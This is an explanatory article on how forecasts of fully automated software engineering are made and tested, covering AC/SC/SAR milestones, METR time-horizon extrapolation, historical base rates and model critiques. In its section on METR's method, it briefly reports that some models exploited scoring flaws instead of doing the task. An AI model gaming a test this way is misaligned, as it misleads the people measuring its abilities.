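# Forecasts of full automation of software engineering: how they are made and how they are tested

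## What full automation of software engineering means and who forecasts it

Software engineering is the work of specifying, building, testing and maintaining computer programs. Full automation would mean that AI does all of this work, from deciding what a system needs to keeping it running years later, with no need for a human engineer. Company leaders, forecasting groups and expert panels have published dates for this event or for something near it, ranging from 2027 into the next century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI improves and partly because they have different events in mind.

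### What software engineers do

Writing code is only part of a software engineer's job. Someone first has to find out what users need, which the users may not know or agree on. In the traditional division of labour described by Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026) in *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, requirements engineers draw out and negotiate what the software must do, architects split the system into parts, and developers turn the parts into source code. Colleagues then review each change and test it for errors. Engineers deploy the program (put it into service), watch it for failures and add capacity when more people use it.

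Maintenance follows and can last for decades. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, complained in MIT's *Can AI really code?* (July 2025) that popular accounts reduce the field to "the undergrad programming part", writing a small function to a given specification. Working engineers also move millions of lines from COBOL, an old business language, to Java. They track down bugs that appear only when two parts of a program run at the same time, document ten-year-old code, and check pull requests, the changes that colleagues propose to the shared code. The article's judgements of what AI could not yet do are old, but its list of tasks still holds.

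Many current forecasts depend on coding agents, which are language models that can open files, write code, run commands, read the results and try again. Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic released to the public in May 2025, is one example. GitHub Copilot, an earlier tool that appeared as a preview in June 2021, suggested lines and functions inside the editor for the programmer to accept or reject (Spargo, 2026, *Satya Nadella admits Microsoft underestimated AI before changing its engineering strategy*).

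### Four claims that pass for one prediction

"AI will replace programmers" can stand for any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. AI writes most lines of code.
2. AI finishes whole tasks alone.
3. A company needs no human software engineers.
4. The occupation of software engineer disappears.

Full automation is the third of these levels. People often use evidence about a lower level to draw conclusions about a higher one, and that inference can fail between any two levels.

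Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code, a forecast about lines of code rather than finished tasks. The blogger Seldo (2026), in *We are all Product Engineers now*, judged in September 2026 that agents wrote code very well but were mediocre at everything that comes afterwards: review, testing, fixing bugs, deployment and monitoring. This is one developer's impression, not a measurement, but it shows how AI can write nearly all the code while people are still needed to turn each draft into a working product.

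Companies may still need engineers even if agents can finish whole tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described an 11-day run in which the agent rewrote a code base from the programming language Zig to Rust after a single prompt, in a talk that Huxiu published in Chinese as *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026). The account comes from the head of the product, and a rewrite is an unusually well-specified job, because the old program already shows what the new one must do. Somebody still had to choose the job and decide what would count as finished. Cherny expects that being a good builder will increasingly depend on posing problems, designing products and understanding users.

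Spargo reports that, by Microsoft's own count, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the main backend branch of one product on 21 October 2026. That is about 135 each, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day, which is too fast for people to have written the code and leaves barely enough time to read it. The engineers still set the requirements and organise the tasks in what Microsoft calls a software factory.

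The clearest cases of software made without engineers are small. Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026), drawing on a CNN report, describes the Mid-Ohio Food Collective, an American food bank where staff without technical training use Claude Code. Its nutrition director made a game for choosing healthier food, modelled on the dating app Tinder, which the team had had in mind since 2017. Frattini and colleagues point to Lovable and Replit Agent, services that produce and update web applications from requests in plain language. A firm whose only software is such an application may well not need an engineer. But this does not abolish the occupation, as the food bank itself employs a director of software engineering. Frattini and colleagues also think that safety-critical systems may follow later, if at all.

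Whether the occupation would survive depends partly on demand for software. Seldo assumes that agents will take over the whole cycle from coding to monitoring, and that demand has no upper limit, since dentists, schools and government departments put up with bad websites because good ones cost too much. Cheaper software would then mean more software. But extra demand keeps engineers in work only if some part of the work stays with them. Seldo thinks engineers will still have to find out what people want, because no machine can take over that part. Anyone who believes this is not forecasting full automation, however much of the cycle agents take over. Prospects may also differ within the occupation. Looking at labour statistics in July 2026, Seldo found that the market for junior programmers had collapsed while the market for senior ones was growing.

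News outlets can report the same remark as different forecasts. Infobae reports that Cherny predicted software-engineering jobs would start to disappear before the end of 2026. iDNES.cz's *Muž, který naučil AI programovat. Boris Cherny z Anthropicu mění práci lidí*, which also draws on CNN, dates his prediction to March and reports that he said the profession would begin to change markedly by the end of the year. In both versions, he suggests that engineers may get a new title, such as "builder", and will do more than they do now. Anyone grading his forecast would first have to decide whether he predicted that the occupation would disappear or that it would change and get a new name.

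### Automated coder, superhuman coder, superhuman AI researcher

Forecasters try to avoid this vagueness by defining milestones. Three milestones recur, all from the AI Futures Project or people close to it. This forecasting group, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says roughly that an automated coder (AC) exists once the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition. An AI is an AC if, placed in the present day and given 5% of the company's computing power, it would let the company work as fast with AI coders and no human ones as it would with human coders and no AI.

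This definition requires only parity, which is weaker than full automation. Suppose that human coders alone produce 100 units of work a month, that the AI alone also produces 100, and that the two together produce 200. The AI meets the definition, but dismissing the engineers would halve the output, so no sensible company would do it. Full automation requires the AI alone to produce about as much as the AI and engineers together. AC therefore sits just below the third rung. It also covers only coding at an AI company, which excludes much of what engineers do for outside customers.

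The superhuman coder (SC) of the *AI 2027* forecasts is more demanding. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* requires that a company be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and that each agent finish coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would be able to run 3,000 agents, each doing a month of the best engineer's coding work in a day. Human coders would add almost nothing, so SC reaches the third rung for coding, but it does not include choosing which experiments to run. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland calls SC similar to AC but somewhat stronger.

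A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) covers that choice as well. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Under the group's 2025 definition, an SAR must qualify as an AC and also match the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. SAR belongs on the third rung for an AI company's researchers as well as its coders, with the same reservation about parity. None of the three milestones reaches the fourth rung, since even an SAR could work inside one company for a year while banks and hospitals went on hiring engineers.

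AC and SAR are hard to test in practice because they depend on what a company would prefer if it had to choose. No company has to, so outsiders see only engineers and AI being used together. Layoffs would not settle the matter, since companies dismiss people for many reasons, and neither would continued hiring, since engineers can still be useful once an AC exists. The blog Planned Obsolescence has a similarly hypothetical definition for the full automation of AI research: if the leading company fired its whole technical staff, its progress on benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This is closer to the third rung, because it compares AI alone with AI and people together. If the same limit were applied to coding, the AI in the example above would not meet it, with a loss of 50%. But nobody is going to run the experiment. The post also warns that, for forecasters who expect the milestone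 within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

Even with access to a company's internal records, outsiders can struggle to tell how close it is to SAR. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, investigated Anthropic's own research for 11 weeks in 2026. Human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. So Anthropic had not reached SAR, but it is harder to tell how close it had come. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic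 in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Where the forecasts come from

Forecasts of these milestones come from four sources. One is trend extrapolation, which extends the curve of a steadily growing quantity to the date when it reaches the level that the forecaster equates with automation. A model adds causes to the curve, such as AI speeding up its own development. Lifland and colleagues did both in November 2026. Their simple extrapolations, one of them based on the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their fuller model, restricted to runs that fit METR's estimate of how much AI had sped Anthropic up, gave a median of February 2027. They all now think SAR is likely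 to arrive in 2027, which implies that automated coding is likely by then too, since an SAR must also be an AC. Their largest source of evidence is the METR report, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind the forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter TheZvi, welcomed the direction of the change but put SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Surveys, expert panels and forecasting sites collect many people's judgements. In its review of methods, the AI Futures Project cites a December 2025 aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where members of the public forecast events, which gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation, a gap of 69 years between descriptions that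 sound nearly alike. Neither source is about software engineers in particular.

Company leaders make predictions in interviews and on stage, usually without a method. Spargo reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that he had once wondered whether software engineers would still be needed. He now expects the profession to continue with different daily work. His forecast amounts to rejecting the fourth rung, but not the lower ones.

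Scenarios describe a future in detail so that people can examine it. Frattini and colleagues imagine "software engines", groups of agents that build and update systems directly from users' requests while the remaining engineers look after the engines. Of four industry managers asked to rate the scenario's plausibility on a five-point scale, three gave it the top mark. The fourth gave it 2, arguing that engineers know things they cannot put into words and so cannot hand over to an agent. The scenario has no date, and "plausible" meant only that it might possibly happen. *AI 2027* is a scenario with dates, and it placed the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher within months of each other in 2027.

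### Medians and conditions

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, but it doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In December 2025, Lifland's median for automated coding was mid-2032. In the full distribution, which the AI Futures Project published, he gave a 10% chance that it would come before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. The early date is five years before his median, and the late date is more than fifty years after it. An automated coder arriving in 2029 or 2045 would be consistent with his forecast.

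Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" by governments or companies. An overall forecast must also account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. Including the chance of a slowdown moves the forecast from above 50% to below it, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

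If a deliberate slowdown comes, the condition fails and the forecast lapses, so a missed date would count neither for nor against the forecasters. Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, so they hope that their own condition will fail. The condition also makes it harder to compare forecasts over time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that until August 2026 the forecasters had not settled whether their dates allowed for slowdowns. Their documentation implied that the dates did, while some of the forecasters assumed the opposite.

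## Earlier predictions that programmers would no longer be needed

Most of the dates in current forecasts are still in the future, so the forecasters' accuracy is largely unknown. Older predictions are easier to check. Since about 1960, scientists, authors and software sellers have announced that programmers would soon be unnecessary. The share of these predictions that came true gives a base rate for judging new forecasts, but it depends heavily on which predictions are included and what it would take for one to be right.

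### What the predictors said

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that it was "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. He was responding to a real worry among managers of that period, who resented programmers as a threat to their own position (Ensmenger, 2003, *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over*). Neither outcome occurred, but Simon's prediction isn't strictly false, because it only compares how likely the two outcomes were and gives no date.

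The date usually attached to Simon's prediction comes from his broader claim in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. AGIRecord, an anonymous online list of AI predictions, lists this claim as incorrect because no such machine existed in 1985. Simon had made an early attempt at a program that writes programs, the "heuristic compiler" of 1961, which is one of two old systems revived in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026). By 1967, employers in the United States had at least 100,000 programmers but, according to industry observers, needed 50,000 more.

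In February 1981 a British magazine introduced The Last One, a program that might be "the last one ever written by a human being" (Tebbutt, 1981, *The Last One*). The user described the data files, then outlined a new program by choosing steps from menus. The Last One prompted the user for any missing details and wrote the code in BASIC, a simple programming language. It produced one version that followed the user's outline and another reorganised for efficiency, then tested them against each other and kept the better one. Most of the programs Tebbutt saw were 100 to 200 lines long and took five or six minutes to generate. He called them bug-free, but a mistake in the user's design still produced a program that did the wrong thing. The makers hoped that a later version would also do the design, using users' answers to questions about their needs.

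Tebbutt thought that pure coders would have to change jobs, but he did not expect mass unemployment. He thought cheaper software would expand the market and improve the prospects of computing staff in general. He was right about employment, but The Last One did little to bring this about. In September 1981, Practical Computing (1981) ran an article on the hype around the product. People continued to write programs, including the upgrades that its makers had planned.

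James Martin's *Application development without programmers* (1982) first appeared in 1981 as a report for data-processing managers. Its preface, which Willison quotes in a blog post with the same title as the book, is more cautious than the title. Martin observed that computers had become cheaper than people and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking fast. He concluded that most future computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers", helped by languages in which users state the result they want instead of the steps to reach it. He set no date in that passage. Taken literally, his prediction was right, since most computer owners have never employed a programmer. But the number of programmers can rise even as the number per computer falls, as long as the number of computers grows faster.

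Charles Rich and Richard Waters rejected the popular idea that a system with knowledge only of programming could turn a user's brief requirement into an efficient program, in any field and without human help. Aalto University's *Automated Software Engineering Myth* quotes their 1988 description of this idea, which they attributed to people at cocktail parties. Since the 1970s, they had worked on MIT's Programmer's Apprentice, an assistant that handled routine details while a person made the larger decisions and checked the results. Rich and Waters objected that only a system that knows the user's field can fill the gaps in a brief requirement, so a general system would have to be an expert in every field, including those that nobody had yet invented. Requirements also change as people work on the problem, so there is never a complete version to hand over. They correctly expected more programming,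 because end users would also write things such as spreadsheet macros.

### The number of programmers since 1945

The longest run of comparable figures is for the United States and covers only 2000 to 2019. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a blog post by a computer science lecturer, takes these figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The earlier figures in the table come from Ensmenger.

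| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | none | none | the occupation did not exist |
| 1967 | at least 100,000 | no separate count | industry estimate |
| 2000 | about 700,000 | about 700,000 | full-time employees |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1.71 million | same survey as 2000 |
| 2024 | 121,200 | about 1.7 million | after a reclassification |

Combined employment in the two occupations grew by about half, from 1.4 million in 2000 to 2.1 million in 2019. The 2024 figures are not part of the same series, so some of the apparent fall in programmers since 2019 may come from a different way of counting. The totals also don't show differences by age, including recent losses among young developers. Worldwide figures are rougher. *Developer Population to Grow to Nearly 19 Million by 2010* (Morgan, 2007) reported an estimate by the research firm Evans Data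 of just over 13 million programmers in 2006.

### How "programming" came to mean the layer above

Several times, a tool took over one layer of the work, and people began to use "programming" for the layer above it. In the late 1940s the computer pioneers Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann separated planning from coding. A planner, usually a scientist, analysed the problem and designed the procedure, and a low-status coder, usually a woman, translated it into steps for the machine. Ensmenger shows that this division failed on ENIAC, an early American computer, because the coders often had to return to the mathematics to make a program work. Companies later dropped the distinction and called the whole job programming.

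The promoters of FORTRAN and COBOL, programming languages of the 1950s, hoped to do without skilled programmers. The languages removed much of the machine-level detail from programming, and COBOL resembled English so that inexperienced people could use it. Managers still did not write their own programs, and Ensmenger finds that the new languages raised programmers' status by leaving them more time for analysis and design.

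The employment figures after 2000 fit this pattern. In the official classification, a computer programmer writes code to somebody else's design, while a software developer also works out what to build. Between 2000 and 2019, the number of programmers fell by 39%, while the number of developers grew to almost two and a half times its 2000 level. Some of this change may come from employers giving similar jobs a grander title. *tl;dr* (2024) describes the same shift after the arrival of compilers, which translate high-level languages into machine code, and expects it to happen again with generative AI.

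Programming can also continue under another job title. *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers* (2009) mocks a seller who promised that business analysts would build applications directly, ten times as fast and without programmers. Even if the tool worked that well, analysts who spent the week building applications would be programmers in all but title, so the occupation would have survived.

### Brooks, and Frey and Osborne

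Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's troubled OS/360 operating system, made an unusually clear prediction in his essay "No Silver Bullet" (1986). He wrote that no single development in technology or management would by itself bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. *The Rise and Fall(?) of Software Engineering* (Mastropaolo, Escobar-Velásquez and Linares-Vásquez, 2024) credits the idea to his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, but the essay first appeared in that book in the 1995 edition.

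Brooks divided the work into an essential part, deciding exactly what the software must be, and an accidental part, expressing that decision in code. If the essential part takes a share *e* of the time and a tool makes everything else *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*)/*k*).

However large *k* is, the overall gain cannot exceed 1/*e*, so a tenfold gain is possible only if the essential part takes no more than a tenth of the time. The industry analyst Willis Ware, whom Ensmenger cites, estimated in 1965 that analysing and defining the problem took at least half of all programming hours. If *e* is 0.5, a tool that wrote code instantly would at most double the output.

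When the ten years ended in 1996, no single tool was generally accepted to have produced a tenfold gain, so Brooks was right. But his prediction was hard to disprove, because software productivity has no agreed unit and the words "by itself" allow a defender to divide any large gain among several tools. People who cite the essay against today's coding agents are relying on its argument, since its prediction has expired. That argument limits only tools that leave the essential part of the work to people, which full automation by definition does not do.

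In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to the full set. Computer programmers received a probability of 48%, systems software developers 13% and applications developers 4%. The model treated creative and social demands as obstacles to automation, which lowered the probabilities for jobs that include design and produced a division close to the one between coders and planners.

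Since then, the number of programmers has fallen and the number of developers has grown, as the gap suggests. This is weak support, because programmer numbers had been falling since about 2000 and the probabilities concerned what machines could do, not whom employers would keep. As a statement about capability, the gap looks less convincing than it did in 2013, since agents now write code for both occupations. The forecast can't be formally judged yet, because Frey and Osborne's "perhaps a decade or two" runs to 2033. One occupation also can't show whether 48% was a good estimate. A grader would have to check whether about half of all the occupations rated near 48% turned out to be automatable.

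### Calculating the base rate

A forecaster should write the rule for counting past predictions before looking at the outcomes. Under one such rule, the forecaster includes any claim made before 2022 that a particular technology would make programmers unnecessary, and counts it as true if paid programming jobs had largely disappeared by the date it gave. If a claim gave no date, the forecaster allows twenty years, the period Simon used.

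The rule excludes Marvin Minsky's 1967 statement that artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, and Japan's Fifth Generation project of 1982, which spent about ¥57 billion on machines meant to reason in logic. Both disappointed, but neither was a forecast about programmers. The rule also excludes Brooks, as well as Rich and Waters, because they predicted that programmers would still be needed. MUSE, a US Defense Department project, is too recent. *Do we really need to learn to code* (2014) reports its director's promise that someone who knew nothing about programming languages would be able to program a computer. Under the twenty-year rule, that claim stays open until 2034.

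Five cases remain: the hopes for COBOL (1959), Simon, The Last One, Martin's title, and the specialist Ezra Ben-Kochav, whose views the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* printed in 1987 under a headline calling programming a profession with no future. None came true. A base rate of 0 out of 5 would imply that the event is impossible, which five cases can't establish. Laplace's rule, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With *s* successes in *n* cases, the estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/7, or about 14%.

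Other defensible ways of counting give different answers:

| Counting method | Cases | Came true | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five predictions | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| One per wave of technology | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| All five, with Martin judged on his preface | 5 | 1 | 29% |
| Only predictions with their own date | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The second row treats The Last One, Martin and Ben-Kochav as one case, because all three predictions were made in response to the same generation of tools and would have been wrong together. The estimate in the last row is high only because one case can barely move it from the 50% at which Laplace's rule starts. Even with all five cases, the same assumptions give a 5% chance that the true rate is above 39%.

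### How much the base rate proves

The sample is also biased, because these cases were remembered by people who collect failed predictions. Nobody keeps a list of the correct predictions, such as that hand-written machine code would become rare or that clerks would produce their own reports. A record of predictions that a tool would take over a layer of programming would contain many successes. A better sample would take every relevant prediction from, say, twenty years of one trade magazine. The shortage of graded cases affects AI forecasting in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under researchers' direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

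Even a perfect sample of past predictions would give little evidence about when a one-time event will happen, because every prediction that comes due before the event fails. Simon's prediction for 1985 was wrong whether full automation arrives in 2030 or never, so its failure hardly helps to choose between those two outcomes.

Earlier predictions that programmers would no longer be needed help show how much weight a new one deserves. Suppose a forecaster initially gives full automation within some period a 5% chance. Prominent people would announce it 90% of the time if it were really coming, and 60% of the time if it were not, because every new generation of tools provokes such claims. Hearing the announcement then raises the probability to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.57), or about 7%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why confident statements alone should change a forecast very little.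 Separate studies examine the related question of whether experts' AI predictions tend to be too early.

The strongest objection to using the base rate is that the tools have changed. COBOL required exact statements, and The Last One required a design. Neither could turn an ordinary-language request into a working program. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray called automatic programming a "Holy Grail" that researchers had sought for 45 years. A computer would pass his test if it could replace a company's programming staff and produce a better result in no more time than dealing with the staff would take. Language models have brought the first part of this test within reach. The food bank employees who made a game with Claude Code did roughly what MUSE's director had promised, though by a different method.

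Some of the old reasons for failure have therefore weakened more than others. Rich and Waters thought it absurd to expect a program to be expert in every field, but that looks less absurd now that models are trained on text from nearly every field. Their point about requirements still holds, because users still change their minds when they see a result. An agent can produce a new version within minutes, but someone still has to judge whether it is what was wanted. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* argues that no tool has ever taken over this judgment. That is a fair description of the past, but it doesn't show that people will keep this work, since the pattern lasts only as long as there is a higher layer of work for them to move to.

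A reasonable starting probability for a claim that programmers will be unnecessary within twenty years is perhaps 10 to 20%, and good evidence about current tools should change it substantially. Forecasts that AI will write most code or finish whole tasks are consistent with the history, because automation of that kind has succeeded before. But the history is a reason to ask anyone predicting the end of the occupation who will decide what the software should do, and what evidence there is that AI can take over that part.

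## Forecasting from the length of tasks that AI can finish

Forecasters of coding automation cite METR's time horizon more than any other evidence about current tools. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered it the best single piece of evidence about coding automation, despite its flaws. A forecaster starts from the length of task that AI can finish now, decides what length would let a company do without engineers, and works out how long the trend would take to reach it.

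### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish the task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times of the people who checked the task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check.

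METR then connects a model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts this set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set, for about 1,000 runs in total. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct those runs' scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. One way to write it is

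*p* = 1 / (1 + (*d*/*H*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *d* is the task's length in human time, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported. Those two points give a *b* of about 0.81. The same curve then implies 94% success on a five-minute task and 26% on an eight-hour one.

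Two estimates of the length of tasks that AI can finish can differ widely and both be right if they use different success rates. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that agents could reliably complete tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. At about the same time, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the leading model succeeded around half the time on tasks of about five hours.

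A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success on tasks at its horizon is about even overall, but it varies from task to task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next fault, can count as a long task.

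### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the forecast is

time to go = doubling time × log2(required horizon / present horizon).

In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was 3.1 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If full automation requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 645, which is 9.3 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 645). At four months per doubling, it would reach 2,000 hours in 37 months, in mid-2029. At seven months per doubling, it would take 65 months, until late 2031.

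*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the length of tasks AI can finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days over the full series, but 89 days, or about three months, since 2024. In April, Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of four months and Lifland on four and a half, both based on METR's data.

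The table starts from 3.1 hours in May 2026 and uses requirements that forecasters have chosen for a coding milestone, either the automated coder (AC) or the superhuman coder (SC).

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | 3 months each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic, 2025) | 6.3 | December 2027 | June 2028 | January 2030 |
| 1 year (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | 9.3 | September 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
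| 3 years (Kokotajlo, until April 2026) | 10.9 | early 2029 | start of 2030 | September 2032 |
| 10 years (Lifland, 2025) | 12.7 | July 2029 | July 2030 | September 2033 |

The doubling time affects the forecast date most, because it applies to every doubling still to come. If the required task length is one working year, lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date by 28 months. With a four-month doubling time, raising the required length from one working year to three adds only about six months, and it would have to rise to 128 working years to add 28 months.

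Errors in the present horizon matter even less. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours rather than 3.1, which would bring the date forward by six weeks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date by about five months if horizons double every four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, which would shift the date by less than four months. The check did not cover the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the doubling time could be wrong too.

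Forecasters therefore have to choose which period of the past trend to extend, and the data don't determine that choice. The METR researcher made her forecasts for 2026 in January, when the 2019–2025 trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, and in May METR estimated Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

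The faster trend could also end. An early-2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A company can multiply its spending on this training only while that spending is a small part of its budget. The post therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles three more times at four months each, and every seven months after that, it reaches the one-year requirement in January 2031, much closer to the slow forecast than to the fast one.

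### How long a task would be long enough?

Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or even to AC. Kokotajlo cut his requirement for AC from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change may have been sound, but it was based on his judgement rather than a measurement. A year earlier, Lifland had chosen ten years and Nikola Jurkovic a month and a half, a factor of 80 apart, though both were working on the same model of SC.

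Forecasters ask for horizons of months or years because they expect an AI to do worse in a real company than on METR's tasks. If an AI could do everything an engineer does in a week, a horizon of a week might be enough, since a company could give it a new week's work every Monday. METR warns that its task times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor than to those of someone who knows the project, and that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. A requirement of one year is therefore partly a guess about how much worse an AI will do in a real company.

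The guess would also be hard to check with METR's method. To time a one-year task, METR would have to employ several professionals for a year each, and the models would have changed completely by the time those people finished. Length may also be the wrong measure for some of the work. For example, an engineer can spend an hour finding out that a customer has asked for the wrong thing. If an AI cannot do that, the engineer would still be needed even if the AI had a ten-year horizon on coding tasks.

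The forecast also depends on the required success rate. On GPT-5's curve, the 99% horizon is about 30 seconds, which is 5.7 doublings below the 80% horizon. Requiring 99% success instead of 80% would therefore add almost two years to the forecast at four months per doubling. Extending a fitted curve that far is unreliable. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, but it expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. A company may not need 99% success, since people also fail and an agent that can test its work can try again.

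The method is less sensitive to these disagreements than their size suggests, because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the horizon. At four months per doubling, Jurkovic and Lifland's factor of 80 moves the date by 25 months. That is tolerable in a forecast for the 2030s but not in one meant to distinguish 2027 from 2029. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had itself concluded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to AC, and it now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers.

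### Whether growth is faster than exponential

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. The model behind the SC forecasts of April 2025 gave roughly 40% weight to a different curve, on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1.

With *T* at four months, the 9.3 doublings to one working year take 25 months instead of 37, which moves the date from June 2029 to June 2028. Raising the requirement to three years now moves the date only to August 2028, and raising it to ten years moves it only to October 2028. The total time never exceeds 10*T*, or 40 months, however large *n* becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029.

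The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, made this property central to a long critique published in mid-2025. The forecast from such a curve barely depends on how good AI is today. When a Reddit user changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date for SC was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The modellers had also kept the 10% figure fixed, although few inputs affected the result more. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data and found that they fit almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

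The model's "exponential" option also grew faster than exponentially, because it included a speed-up from AI helping with AI research. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was more than 60% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3 to 30%.

The modellers had offered several arguments for the curve. Moving from one-month to two-month tasks may take fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. An AI better than people at everything might have no limit on task length, though they were unsure of this argument. The length of tasks that AI can finish had also been doubling faster recently. titotal doubted the first argument because an amateur can often finish a week-long job with tutorials, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. titotal also considered the faster doublings weak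 evidence for this curve, because many other curves would fit them.

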